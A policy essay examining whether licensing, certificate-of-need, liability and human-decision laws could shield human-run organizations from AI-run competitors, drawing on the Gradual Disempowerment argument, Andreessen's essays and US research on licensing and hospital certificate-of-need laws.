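# Licensing, Liability and Human-Decision Laws as Protection for Human-Run Organizations

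## How a legal rule could protect an organization run by people

Many laws reserve work, markets or decisions for people. A state may let only licensed doctors prescribe drugs, bar a hospital from opening until its owner proves a public need for it, hold professionals liable for their mistakes, or require an official to decide a claim for benefits. Legislatures wrote most of these laws to protect patients and clients, and often to protect people already in the trade. Now that AI systems can do much professional work, the same laws might also keep human-run organizations in business. A human-run organization is a firm or agency in which people make the ordinary decisions, even if they use AI as a tool. Its competitor is the AI-run organization, in which AI systems make those decisions, even if people own the organization or sign for it. For example, a law firm is human-run if its partners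 choose and settle the cases, even if software drafts every page, but AI-run if software chooses and settles the cases and a partner signs.

### The selection argument and Andreessen's answer to it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that competition could push out human-run organizations. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that handed over those decisions would then gain on one that kept strict human oversight, and investors would move their money to it. After enough rounds of this, most of the remaining firms would be ones that gave up control, though nobody planned it. A manager who disliked the result could hold out only as long as the firm could bear the cost. Firms also have other reasons to replace people. They can copy an AI system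 for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train, and once people expect machines to take over a task, they stop paying to train anyone for it.

Kulveit and colleagues care about this because they think economies and governments serve people partly out of need. A state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If the state no longer depends on them, that reason weakens, even if elections continue.

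This argument is based on incentives. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how quickly a firm falls behind by keeping people in charge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted AI progress as an assumption such accounts share. The argument also assumes that the faster firm may lawfully compete.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI cannot raise overall unemployment because the law will keep it out of the sectors where most people work. "AI is already illegal for most of the economy," he wrote in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, an essay he published in 2023 under the name pmarca. He started from a chart of inflation-adjusted prices in a dozen sectors. Prices fall where anyone may freely apply new technology, as with televisions, and rise in health care, education and housing,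 where he blames licensing, cartels and regulators who serve the industries they regulate. He argues that as the regulated sectors get more expensive, they take up a growing share of the economy, reaching 99% at the limit. Mollman (2023), in the Fortune article *Marc Andreessen*, traced the idea to a 2017 talk in which Andreessen divided the economy into a fast sector and a slow one, and worried that the slow one would take over the rest.

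Andreessen does not recommend this arrangement. In *Followup To Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* he called it terrible for consumers, while insisting that most jobs are "totally safe from AI, regardless of how good AI gets." He repeated the argument in 2024 on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, telling the economist Tyler Cowen that doctor licensing and teachers' unions could in effect outlaw AI health care and AI education. In the January 2026 podcast interview *Marc Andreessen*, he described doctors, nurses and hospitals as cartels that will block whatever threatens their jobs.

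The price chart is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Prices in health care and education can rise without any ban on technology. The economist William Baumol gave the standard alternative explanation decades ago. When an hour of work in a service produces little more than it used to, the service must become more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. Andreessen himself cites subsidies as another cause in his follow-up. The word "illegal" also overstates what the law prohibits. A rule that bars ChatGPT from holding a medical license does not stop a licensed doctor from consulting it, or a hospital from using it to schedule staff and send bills.

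Fortune (2026) contrasts the view of Andreessen's firm with that of the economist Anton Korinek, who expects that if the quest for artificial general intelligence succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy." Andreessen could accept this forecast about what machines will be able to do, because his argument rests on what the law lets them do. The two positions differ on whether the law would hold once breaking or changing it became very profitable. Andreessen has hedged on this, allowing in the January 2026 interview that AI might lead society to revisit its restrictions for the first time in decades.

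### Four kinds of rule

An occupational license is government permission that a person needs to do a given kind of paid work. Each license has a scope of practice, the set of tasks its holder may perform, so a surgeon may lawfully do things a nurse may not. Andreessen thinks ChatGPT is almost certainly a better doctor than most people's doctor, but it cannot prescribe because it cannot get a license. An AI-run business can often hire a licensed person, however. Licenses might also become available to AI. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that markets may need a "digital analog of occupational licensing", with special training for AI agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure. Economists have measured how licensing affects competition among people, but a license open to machines would let AI-run firms compete too.

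Entry permits apply to organizations. A certificate of need, for example, is state permission to open or expand a health facility or service, based on a finding of public need. Many cities have similarly capped the number of taxis. These permits are a formidable barrier because a newcomer can be competent, cheap and well funded and still be refused one. But they are poorly suited to selecting for human control, because regulators consider how many beds or cabs an area needs and pay little attention to who or what will run them. Rules on approving products before sale can likewise treat human and AI work the same. Andreessen pointed out to Cowen that a drug designed by AI needs Food and Drug Administration approval exactly as any other drug does.

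Liability and fiduciary duties make someone answer for harm after it happens, rather than forbidding conduct in advance. Negligence law holds professionals to a standard of care, meaning the level of competence it expects, and a fiduciary duty requires someone to act loyally and carefully in another's interest. These duties favor human-run organizations if clients and insurers want a person who will answer for a decision and nobody will take responsibility for an AI's decisions. Hadfield and Koh show how unsettled the question of responsibility for AI agents is. Lawmakers could tie every AI agent to a registered person or company that answers for everything the agent does. Yet few legal regimes hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and ordinary agency law, which governs acting through others, limits an employer's or client's liability to acts within the agent's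 actual or apparent authority. It is hard to say where that authority ends when the instruction was "go make $1 million". Alternatively, lawmakers could let AI agents hold assets and be sued in their own names, a step toward AI-run companies as a legal form. If courts instead excuse harm that nobody foresaw, victims bear the loss, and the AI-run firm faces less liability than a human professional would.

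A human-decision mandate requires that a human make or review a given kind of decision. A person's sign-off satisfies such a law, however little time or thought goes into it, and this causes much of the trouble with mandates. Mandates can also make decisions less accurate. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by Zhong in which work passes along a chain of people and machines, each of which may correct errors or add new ones. In the model, whoever has the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should decide last. Hadfield and Koh thought in 2025 that this was still likely to be a human, but not inevitably so. They cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which handing the task wholly to AI worked better than combining AI with people. Where AI alone is more accurate, defenders of a mandate need a reason for it other than accuracy.

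### Jobs, market position and control

A rule might protect a person's job, a firm's position in its market, or human control of the firm's decisions. These are easy to confuse because they mostly went together in ordinary firms of the past, but they don't have to.

If a hospital holds the only certificate of need in its county, no rival can open there. This removes one pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the hospital won't lose business to a more automated local competitor if its owners keep people in charge. But the owners are still free to let software decide admissions, staffing, purchasing and prices, and to keep the savings.

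An AI-run entrant might hire a single license holder to satisfy the state. This gives one person a job, but the established practices in town lose their clients, and the license holder approves what the software has already decided. In a partnership of two lawyers who make every decision themselves while AI does the work of a hundred associates, people still run the firm, but the associates' jobs are gone. A firm can also keep human control and lose its market position, as when a bank obeys a law requiring a person to decide every loan and then loses its borrowers to a lender abroad.

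Andreessen could be right about employment and the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear could still happen. A hospital could keep every doctor and nurse on the payroll while software ran it. Jobs matter to their argument because people whom an institution needs can influence it by refusing to cooperate. Their influence depends on how badly the institution needs them. Professionals who must spend an hour on every case can halt the business by walking out, but walking out achieves little if the law requires only thirty seconds and other license holders would gladly take the job.

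### How much human time the law would have to require

An invented example makes the point about time more exact. The figures are illustrative and come from no real industry.

A human-run firm uses M = 60 minutes of professional time per case, at w = $2 a minute, so a case costs it wM = $120. An AI-run rival spends a = $5 on computing, plus the cost of m minutes of human time that the law requires. The rival's cost per case is

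a + wm = 5 + 2m dollars.

| Human minutes required (m) | AI-run firm's cost | Human-run firm's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $125 | $120 |
| 57.5 | $120 | $120 |
| 10 | $25 | $120 |
| 0.5 | $6 | $120 |

The human-run firm can match its rival on price only if a + wm is at least wM. Rearranged, the condition is

m ≥ M − a/w = 60 − 5/2 = 57.5 minutes.

The law would have to require almost as much human time as the human-run firm already uses. Ten minutes of real attention to every case would be a strict rule by most standards, but the AI-run firm's costs would still be about a fifth of its competitor's. Cheaper computing raises the required time further, to 59.5 minutes at a = $1.

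If clients will pay $20 extra to deal with a human-run firm, the threshold drops to 47.5 minutes. The human-run firm can also buy the same tools. If it also spends $5 on computing and cuts its professional time to 20 minutes a case, its cost falls to $45, and a rule requiring 20 minutes is enough for parity. This is probably the most hopeful version of the example for human control, because the law need only require the time that people in the firm spend deciding. It is much less hopeful for jobs, since two thirds of the professional work is gone.

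Andreessen thinks regulation shuts AI out, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think it burdens human labor through minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems face few such costs. The example shows how both can be right, because they are talking about different laws. Licensing and human-decision mandates raise m, while employment law and payroll taxes raise w, which adds more to the costs of a firm that uses more human minutes. If new charges push w from $2 to $2.50, the human-run firm's cost rises to $150, while a rival with ten required minutes pays $30. The gap grows from $95 to $120.

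Liability adds an expected cost to each case. Without any required minutes, the AI-run firm pays $5 per case, so liability alone would have to add $115 more to its costs than to the human-run firm's to make the two equal. If a serious error costs $10,000 in damages, the AI-run firm would need to make such errors in 1.15 more cases per hundred than the human-run firm does. If it makes fewer errors, and courts treat both firms alike, liability increases its cost advantage.

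If the law bans AI-run firms from selling a service, human-run firms keep their customers however little computing costs, and nobody has to measure people's time. But the regulator must still decide which firms are AI-run. A firm whose human chief executive signs everything will claim to be human-run, so the regulator again has to determine how much of the deciding that person does.

If prices follow costs, customers pay $120 per case under either the ban or a 57.5-minute rule for something the AI-run firm could supply for $5. Over a million cases a year, the difference comes to $115 million, a large reward for anyone who finds a way around the law or persuades a legislature to change it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value a restriction on AI sacrifices, the greater the incentive to circumvent it. They expect such restrictions to serve mostly as stopgaps.

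### How a rule gives way

The easiest way around a rule is often avoidance, in which a firm arranges its business so that the rule does not apply, even though the statute has not changed. The firm offers legal information instead of legal advice, or wellness coaching instead of medicine, and leaves customers to apply it to their own situations.

Nominal compliance satisfies the rule but removes its effect. In the example, cutting a ten-minute review to a half-minute sign-off saves $19 a case, and an inspector who looks at the file finds a signature either way. A license holder who works 100,000 minutes a year, a little under 1,700 hours, can handle about 1,670 cases at an hour each, but can sign for 200,000 at half a minute each. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to delegate authority to AI regardless of the spirit of the law, and sometimes regardless of its letter.

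Relocation means serving customers from a place without the rule. It works far better for contract drafting or insurance pricing than for surgery, which has to be done in person. Governments may encourage it through regulatory competition, changing their own rules to attract or keep business. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the gains from AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. They conclude that limits on AI depend on international coordination.

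Legislatures can openly repeal a rule, and they can do it in small steps. A regulatory sandbox, for instance, is a supervised program that suspends some rules for approved firms for a limited time. How long a rule survives depends largely on who lobbies for it. In his follow-up essay, Andreessen described incumbents who lobby constantly and fear new technology more than any other change. That plausibly explains why doctors would defend medical licensing, but it works less well for an incumbent that wants to automate. A hospital with the county's only certificate of need has good reason to defend the certificate, and a growing reason to lobby against any rule that makes it keep people in its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that profit from replacing people will have more money to spend on politics as they grow.

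Andreessen, the best-known proponent of the view that regulation will hold AI back, now advises a government that could loosen it. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), a notice from the Center for Strategic and International Studies for a talk he gave in June 2026, lists him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He warned in the talk that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, according to the summary that accompanies Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026).

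Finally, pre-emption occurs when a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. It matters most in federal countries. American states issue most professional licenses, so an opponent of licensing would ordinarily have to defeat well-organized professions in each state's legislature. Where Congress has the constitutional power to act, a single federal statute could displace all of those rules. Congress could also use that power to set a national minimum of human involvement that no state could undercut to attract business.

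## What occupational licensing has done to competition in the United States

In the United States an occupational license belongs to a worker rather than a firm. About one worker in twenty had a job that required a license around 1950, and more than one in five do now. Economists have spent decades measuring how licensing affects competition, but they have only studied competition between people.

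### How licensing spread

Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed history in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*. They read state and federal laws to find when each state began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. In a June 2026 revision, they estimate that licensing laws covered 5% or 6% of workers in 1950 and cover about 23% today. States first licensed doctors, pharmacists and lawyers in the late 1800s, then hairdressers, sales jobs and the building trades over the next half century. New laws peaked in the early 1970s and have become much rarer since. The growth of occupations that were already licensed would have raised the share to 12% even if states had passed no new laws after 1950, and this kind of growth explains most of the increase since 2000.

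Estimates of the current share of US workers subject to licensing range from about 20% to about 30%, partly because they count different things. Carollo and colleagues count everyone in a licensed occupation, whether or not they hold a license. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* counts people who report holding a license, which gives 21.6%. *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) puts the share at nearly 30%. *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect US Consumers and Workers* (Center for Growth and Opportunity, 2020) attributes the drop that some charts show, from 29% in 2008 to 20% in 2012, to new methods and data sources, and cautions that licensing requirements did not necessarily shrink.

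Licenses are concentrated in a few kinds of work. In the Bureau's figures for 2025, 71.3% of healthcare practitioners and technicians held one, as did 59.8% of people in legal occupations. The share was 8.9% in office and administrative support and 6.4% in computer and mathematical jobs. Nearly four in five workers have no license, so occupational licensing can't justify Andreessen's claim that AI is already illegal for most of the economy. Only 18% of managers hold a license, so licensing law rarely restricts which people can manage a firm or whether an AI can.

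### Entry, pay, prices and quality

*Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* (Jackson 2023), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared the occupations of 12,004 workers in a national survey at their first interview and 15 months later, and matched them to state licensing rules for 54 low- and middle-paid occupations. Licensing an occupation lowered the probability that a worker would switch into it by 2.2 percentage points, or 24%, but had no significant effect on leaving. The estimate excludes people taking their first job and those deterred from high-paid occupations such as surgery and law.

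Jackson attributes the effect largely to fees and to minimum age and education requirements. He also examined the number of exams, but does not list it among the main causes. This makes sense because most people can spare a day for an exam more easily than a year for school. R Street's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026) puts the average requirements for a license at 362 days of education, one exam and almost $300 in fees.

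Licensed workers tend to earn more. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) compared occupations that some American states license and others do not, and found that licensing raises wages and hours but reduces employment. *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* (Makridis and McLaughlin, 2024) compared occupations within the same state and year, and found that a 10% rise in regulatory restrictions led to a 3.3% rise in hourly wages. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) estimated the wage advantage of licensed workers across 44 countries at 6% to 19%. This last estimate is the least certain, because licensed workers may differ from otherwise comparable workers in ways that surveys miss.

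Customers pay for some of this through price increases of 3% to 13% for licensed services, according to Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing*. It is harder to establish whether they get better service in return. Kleiner and Soltas infer that customers value licensed work more highly, enough to offset 80% of the price increase. But in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) found that customers on a large home improvement platform responded more to a professional's reviews than to a verified license. In *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing*, Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine (2026) found that consumer ratings were generally no better where licensing was stricter, and in some cases were worse.

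The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, concludes in *Across Occupations, Research Finds Licensing Benefits Few but Costs Many* that most of the sparse evidence shows little improvement in quality or safety. Its list of studies, *Appendix C*, is less uniform, with a positive result for real estate brokers, no effect for real estate agents and mixed results for dentists. Ratings are a poor guide to quality in medicine, because a patient can like a doctor who has missed a tumor. Jackson suggests that the benefits of licensing are so hard to find because the requirements that keep people out are only loosely related to skill, and being able to pay a fee proves very little about a worker.

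Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing causes an average net loss of 12% of occupational surplus, the value that workers and customers together gain from an occupation. Workers bear 70% of the loss, and their higher wages make up for only 60% of the cost of the required training. Licensing therefore seems to leave even many licensed workers worse off. Workers who were already practicing when the law passed fare best, because most licensing statutes exempt them from at least some of the new requirements.

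### Protecting the public and protecting the trade

There are two standard explanations for why states license so much work. The first is that customers can't judge the competence of a surgeon or an electrician and mistakes can be terrible, so the state checks it for them. The second is capture, the theory the economist George Stigler set out in 1971 that an industry seeks regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, usually to keep out competitors.

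Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, describes licensing on his blog, Conversable Economist, as the product of a "Baptists-and-bootleggers" coalition. Baptists supported legal limits on alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the limits made smuggling profitable. Similarly, people who fear harm from bad practitioners and practitioners who fear competition can both support licensing.

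Carollo and colleagues turn this into a model. A politician chooses training requirements and fees to maximize

Σ b + ψW,

where Σ b is the total political support offered by professional associations, W is the welfare of the public and ψ is the weight the politician gives to it. In equilibrium the politician acts as if each organized group had a weight of 1 + ψ and everyone else had a weight of ψ. If ψ is 0.25, for example, an association's members count for 1.25 and unorganized customers for 0.25, a ratio of five to one. The members want stricter rules than the public would choose if the training costs them less than it costs the average worker. They also gain from rules that customers value, because higher demand raises their pay. The model therefore predicts that states will license dangerous work first, and then go further than they should.

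The history fits both parts of the prediction. Carollo and colleagues scored each occupation on how serious its errors could be, how complex its tasks are and how much it involves dealing with people. An occupation one standard deviation above average on seriousness of errors or complexity was about seven percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state in 2020, and the figure for dealing with people was nine points. Riskier and more complex occupations also tended to be regulated earlier. Barbers and cosmetologists are the notable exception, since every state licenses them even though their work is less risky and less complex than average.

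The best evidence for capture comes from timing. For nine occupations, Carollo and colleagues identified the year practitioners in each state founded an association. Within five years, regulation became about 20 percentage points more likely. Before the associations were founded, these states had followed a similar trend to other states, which makes it less likely that some third cause produced both the associations and the regulation. Civil engineers' associations had no such effect. Their national society had at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills in several states, so the exception fits the idea that associations got what they wanted.

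Competition also prompted regulation. Carollo and colleagues predicted how many European immigrants would enter each occupation in each state before 1940, using where earlier migrants from the same countries had settled and what jobs they held in other states. States were more likely to regulate occupations with more predicted competition. The predictions closely tracked the actual growth in immigrant workers before a state regulated an occupation and did so less closely afterward, which suggests that the laws did shelter native workers. Many of these laws openly favored native workers by requiring American citizenship or English, and a history of Wisconsin's 1913 accountancy law describes its citizenship rule as protection against British competitors.

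The evidence from medicine is less conclusive. Taylor quotes figures from the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson showing that the American population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places in traditional MD programs grew by 34%. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for every place. Taylor sees this as consistent with a policy of restricting supply to keep doctors' pay high. But the bottleneck in these figures is medical school, where places could also be scarce because training doctors is expensive.

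On the whole, the evidence suggests that licensing partly protects the public and partly restricts competition. Carollo and colleagues retell a possibly apocryphal story from 1952 in which a governor asked a trade's representatives whether they wanted to protect the public or eliminate competition, and their spokesman said they were "interested in a little of each."

### Repeal and recognition

States almost never stop licensing an occupation once they start. Thornton and Timmons searched 40 years of state records and found only eight cases in which a state did so. Fewer than 5% of the policies that Carollo and colleagues recorded ended in permanent repeal, and legislatures directly repealed only a fraction of those. More than half of the milder policies, which protected a job title or required workers to register, later became licensing requirements.

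| Year | Occupation and state | How licensing ended | What had followed by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Naturopaths, Virginia | State stopped, partly because only four license holders remained | Attempt to restore it failed |
| 1977 | Private investigators, Colorado | State supreme court struck down the law | Voluntary license from 2011 |
| 1979 | Watchmakers, Wisconsin | State abolished the licensing board | — |
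| 1981 | Funeral directors, Colorado | Legislature repealed it after a review | Frequent attempts to restore it failed |
| 1983 | Barbers, Alabama | State dropped its requirements | State licensed barbers again in 2013 |
| 1983 | Watchmakers, Minnesota | State repealed the law with fewer than 100 watchmakers left | — |
| 1994 | Egg candlers, Colorado | Legislature repealed it after a review | No attempt to restore it |
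| 2004 | Interior designers, Alabama | State court held the law unconstitutional | Protected title only |

None of these repeals involved a large profession giving up its license in the face of a cheaper competitor. In half of the cases, the trade was dwindling or hardly anyone was left to defend the license. Thornton and Timmons say repeals are rare because license holders lobby intensely against them and because sunset reviews, in which a state periodically reconsiders whether to keep a licensing board, are costly.

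Their cases also show that incumbents sometimes support licensing their rivals. Cosmetologists in Alabama supported licensing barbers, but doctors in Virginia opposed licensing naturopaths. Thornton and Timmons suggest that two groups may both gain from licensing if customers already see them as nearly equivalent. If customers see a clear difference, a license would raise the lower-status group's standing and make it a stronger competitor. By that logic, doctors are likely to oppose proposals to license AI itself.

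Reformers have had more success with narrower changes. California required hair braiders to hold a cosmetology license, though most cosmetology schools did not teach braiding, until federal judges struck down the rule. Other reforms address licenses that are valid in only one state. Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner studied interstate moves in 22 occupations that every state licenses, according to the Center for Jobs' *Occupational Licensing Reduces Interstate Mobility* (2026). Makridis and McLaughlin cite their main result, that interstate migration was 36% lower in occupations with state-specific exams.

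FREOPP's *How Occupational Licensing Hurts the Poor and Holds Back Growth in America* argues for universal recognition, under which a state accepts licenses from other states instead of making newcomers qualify again. This would let more people compete for licensed work, though they would still need a license from at least one state. It could also help an AI-run firm that operates nationally, since one license holder could sign its work in several states. Recognition may reduce local practitioners' protection from competition without helping to ensure that humans make the decisions.

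The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing* recommends that states consider replacing mandatory licenses with voluntary certification. Certified people could advertise their qualification, but anyone else could still do the work. An AI-run firm would then not need a license holder, and human-run firms would keep only the customers who cared about the certificate.

### Software that can pass the exam

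Jackson's 24% is an estimate of how many people a license discourages, and it does not apply to software. Training requirements deter people because every entrant has to spend the time and money again, whereas a developer can train a model once and copy it. If states let software qualify by paying the fee and passing the exam, $300 would deter few developers, and 24% would be far too high. The figure is far too low if the law allows only people to hold the license, because all software is then excluded, however well it does on the exam.

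Licensing studies also provide little evidence about AI-run firms that hire a license holder, because they do not measure how many clients one license holder can serve when software does most of the work. The closest evidence comes from Plemmons and colleagues, who found that licensed industries have less self-employment and more employees per establishment. Licensing may therefore favor bigger businesses over people working alone, but that is no reason to expect people to make the decisions in those businesses.

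The wage effect does carry over, and it may hurt the firms that licensing is supposed to protect. Like the payroll taxes in the earlier invented example, it raises costs most for the firm that uses the most professional time. A 15% wage increase, the top of the range that Thornton and Timmons give for licensing's average effect, would add $18 a case to the human-run firm's costs but only $3 for a rival that must use ten minutes of professional time.

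The evidence on quality compares people with more or less training, so it can't show whether an AI system is safe. Nor do weak benefits from an extra year of school mean that a license has no value. Some of what a license certifies has no obvious equivalent for software. *Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing* (Blair and Chung, 2025) found that the wage premium for Black men was largest in licensed occupations that restrict people with felony records. Employers apparently took the license as evidence that its holder had no felony record. For software, customers would need other evidence, such as test results or a record of errors. The home improvement customers who trusted reviews more than licenses might accept that easily, but a repaired roof is easier to judge than legal advice, so I would not extend the finding to every profession.

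The political findings apply best to AI. Native workers facing competition from immigrants were more likely to get regulation, and professionals facing competition from AI have the same motive to ask for it. They also already have professional associations. The citizenship clauses are the closest precedent for a rule that only humans may hold a license, because they excluded people regardless of skill. But in 1973 the US Supreme Court held (In re Griffiths) that Connecticut could not bar noncitizens from practicing law, because the Constitution gives them equal protection. Software has no such right, although a company that owns it could bring a weaker claim of its own.

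Licensing laws have survived for a long time, which is encouraging for human-run organizations, but they have not yet faced pressure from AI-run firms. Licensing raises prices by 3% to 13%, so each customer has little reason to fight it, and the workers it excludes are often poor and unorganized. If AI-run firms could charge far less, as in the invented example, a few well-funded companies would gain from repeal, and they could organize as easily as the professions do. Licensing could also lose the supporters who want it to protect the public if patients and clients came to believe that AI was safer.

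Automation could also weaken the other half of the coalition. A shrinking profession has fewer members to pay dues and lobby legislators, even if its license is still required. Minnesota regulated watchmakers for 40 years and repealed the law when fewer than 100 were left.

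## Certificate-of-need laws for hospitals and clinics

Certificate-of-need laws apply to a handful of industries, including rail transport and moving services, but in the United States they are most prominent in health care, according to Cavanaugh (2026) in *CON Quarterly*. Cavanaugh works for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against these laws.

### How a company gets a certificate, and how a rival can delay it

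Each year, before anyone applies for a certificate, North Carolina's health department and a 25-member council appointed by the governor draw up a plan that estimates how many more beds, operating rooms and scanners each area needs. The estimate is a binding limit. If the estimate is 67 hospital beds, the department can approve no more than 67, however many companies apply.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Article 9. Certificate of Need* requires an applicant to show that local people need the service, that it can pay for the project and find staff, and that no cheaper or more effective alternative exists. The applicant must also show that the project won't unnecessarily duplicate existing services, so a hospital already operating nearby is itself a reason to refuse a new one. The application fee is $5,000 plus 0.3% of the project's cost above $1 million, up to $50,000 in total.

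Anyone, including a competitor, then has 30 days to send written comments. The department holds a public hearing if applicants are competing for the same beds or if the project costs $5 million or more. It has 90 to 150 days to decide, according to NCDHHS's guide, *Overview of Certificate of Need (CON)*.

The statute gives any competitor that provides similar services in the area 30 days to appeal the decision. An administrative law judge then has 270 days to rule. The timetable allows up to 450 days from the start of the review to the judge's ruling, and the loser can still go to the state's Court of Appeals and ask its Supreme Court to hear the case. The department does not issue the certificate until the appeals end. To challenge an approval before the judge, a competitor must deposit a bond worth 5% of the project's cost, up to $50,000. It gets the money back unless a court finds that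 the challenge was frivolous or meant to cause delay. For a $310 million hospital, the cap reduces the bond from $15.5 million to $50,000, which is less than 0.02% of the project's cost.

An appeal by a competitor has delayed a hospital planned near Asheville, North Carolina. HCA Healthcare, a for-profit chain, owns Mission Hospital, the largest in the state's western mountains. In 2022 the state found that four counties in the region needed 67 more beds, and that November it approved a plan by another chain, AdventHealth, to supply them. HCA appealed. KFF Health News' *A North Carolina Hospital Was Slated To Open in 2025* (2025) described the site three years later as a field of dirt. Madison, one of the four counties, had no hospital, and its three ambulances served about 22,000 people. A trip to Mission and back could take more than two hours.

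In December 2025, the state Supreme Court refused to hear HCA's appeal. By then the state had raised its estimate of the need from 67 beds to 222. NCDHHS's *Certificate of Need Certificates Issued* (2025) lists AdventHealth's certificate among the December approvals, with services due to start in February 2028. HCA appealed each time the state awarded beds to AdventHealth, according to Carolina Public Press, a local news outlet. HCA argued that "not all acute care beds are the same" and that the region needed more beds at Mission, which treats the most complicated cases.

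Newcomers also file appeals. In April, WFAE (2026) reported that AdventHealth and UNC Health had both appealed the state's decision on the next batch of beds. In November 2026, the state approved two rival hospitals in coastal Wilmington, with a combined 192 beds. *Novant Health weighs possible appeal after state approves new UNC, Atrium hospitals* (Doherty, 2026) reports that Novant might challenge the decision.

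Each chain in the Asheville dispute takes a position on the law that seems to go against its own interest there. AdventHealth, which waited three years, supports the law, saying it protects rural access to care. HCA's chief executive, Sam Hazen, told Congress in April 2026 that such laws limit competition and raise prices. Large chains are incumbents in some towns and newcomers in others, so they have no fixed interest in keeping the laws.

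### Adoption and repeal

New York passed the first certificate-of-need law in 1964. The usual justification was that insurers and government programs pay most hospital bills, so price competition doesn't stop hospitals from building too much. North Carolina's legislature also found that spare capacity encourages unnecessary treatment, which everyone pays for through taxes and premiums.

A 1974 act of Congress made some federal health funding depend on a state's having a certificate-of-need program by 1979, and offered grants of up to 75% of the state planning agency's annual costs, according to the National Academy for State Health Policy. Every state except Louisiana adopted a program to comply, according to *7 points on CON regulations over the years* in Becker's ASC Review. Congress repealed the requirement in 1986, effective 1987, and a wave of state repeals followed. New Hampshire repealed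 its program in 2016, Florida repealed most of its requirements in 2019, and in 2023 South Carolina repealed all of its requirements except those for nursing homes and a few related to hospitals.

*States overhaul certificate-of-need laws* (2026), from HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, reports that 35 states and Washington, D.C., currently have these laws. The Cato Institute's *Certificate of Need* counts 39 states because it includes laws with a single target, such as Arizona's for ambulances. Thirty states cover four or more services or technologies. In 2020, Indiana regulated one service and Hawaii regulated 28, according to the consultancy Health Management Associates.

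The federal government once paid states to adopt certificate-of-need laws. It now pays them to loosen those laws through a $50 billion rural health program, which scores states partly on whether they do so. HFMA reports that 17 states pledged reforms in their applications, while CBS News' *Trump dangles rural health dollars to push states to change hospital laws* reports six. Tennessee voted in April 2026 to end the requirement for most acute care hospitals starting in July 2030, although it had pledged changes by January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tennessee’s Hospital Rule Changes Trail Its Federal Grant Pledge*. States that break their commitments can lose grant money.

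Other reforms in 2026 made it harder for incumbents to obstruct rivals. Rhode Island stopped direct competitors from opposing applications and raised the cost at which a new facility needs approval to $50 million. Mississippi will make a party that appeals an approval pay the successful applicant's legal fees. But Virginia's legislature defeated two bills that would have created exceptions, and a North Carolina trial court upheld that state's law in December 2025, according to *North Carolina's CON controversy* in Becker's ASC Review. An eye surgeon brought the North Carolina case because he could not operate at his own center, and it was still on appeal in August 2026.

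Incumbents have much less reason to rely on certificate-of-need laws than on occupational licensing, where Thornton and Timmons found only eight repeals in 40 years. A dozen states have abandoned certificates of need altogether, and others have cut the list of projects that need one. Still, most states have kept some version of the requirement in the almost four decades since Congress stopped requiring it.

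### Effects on entry, cost, access and quality

Most recent research on certificate-of-need laws is unfavorable to them. *New Cato report excoriates certificate of need laws* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that Cato, a libertarian think tank, reviewed almost 130 studies and harshly criticized the laws. Much of the research comes from or through organizations that want repeal, so the design of each study matters.

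The economists James Bailey and Shishir Shakya made the broadest estimate of costs, using data on American states from 1980 to 2020. They found that repealing certificate-of-need laws lowered health spending relative to a state's economic output by 7.6%, according to EconoTimes' *Study Links Certificate-of-Need Repeals to Lower Health Spending*. Their data begin before Congress dropped its mandate, so they cover most of the repeals. But states chose whether and when to repeal, and those that did may have been changing other health policies too.

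*Certificate-Of-Need Regulation and Healthcare Service Quality* (Fayissa, Alsaif and colleagues, 2020) studied nursing homes in the 48 contiguous states from 2012 to 2014 and found that health professionals' survey scores were 18% to 24% lower in states with certificate-of-need laws. The study used instrumental variables, a method that is reliable only if it isolates differences in the laws that have no other connection to quality. With only three years of data, there was also little chance to compare a home before and after its state changed the law.

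Most studies of access compare states with and without the laws. Cavanaugh describes one by Kurtis Carlock and colleagues on hip and knee replacements in outpatient surgery centers. Patients from Illinois, which requires certificates, were 3.7 times more likely to have the operation out of state than patients from Indiana, which doesn't require them for surgery. Chicago's closeness to the Indiana border could explain some of the difference. Liam Sigaud, working with the Pacific Legal Foundation, found that states with the laws had 36% fewer emergency departments per 100,000 residents. That comparison is weaker because sparsely populated states such as Wyoming and the Dakotas have no such laws and need more emergency departments per person.

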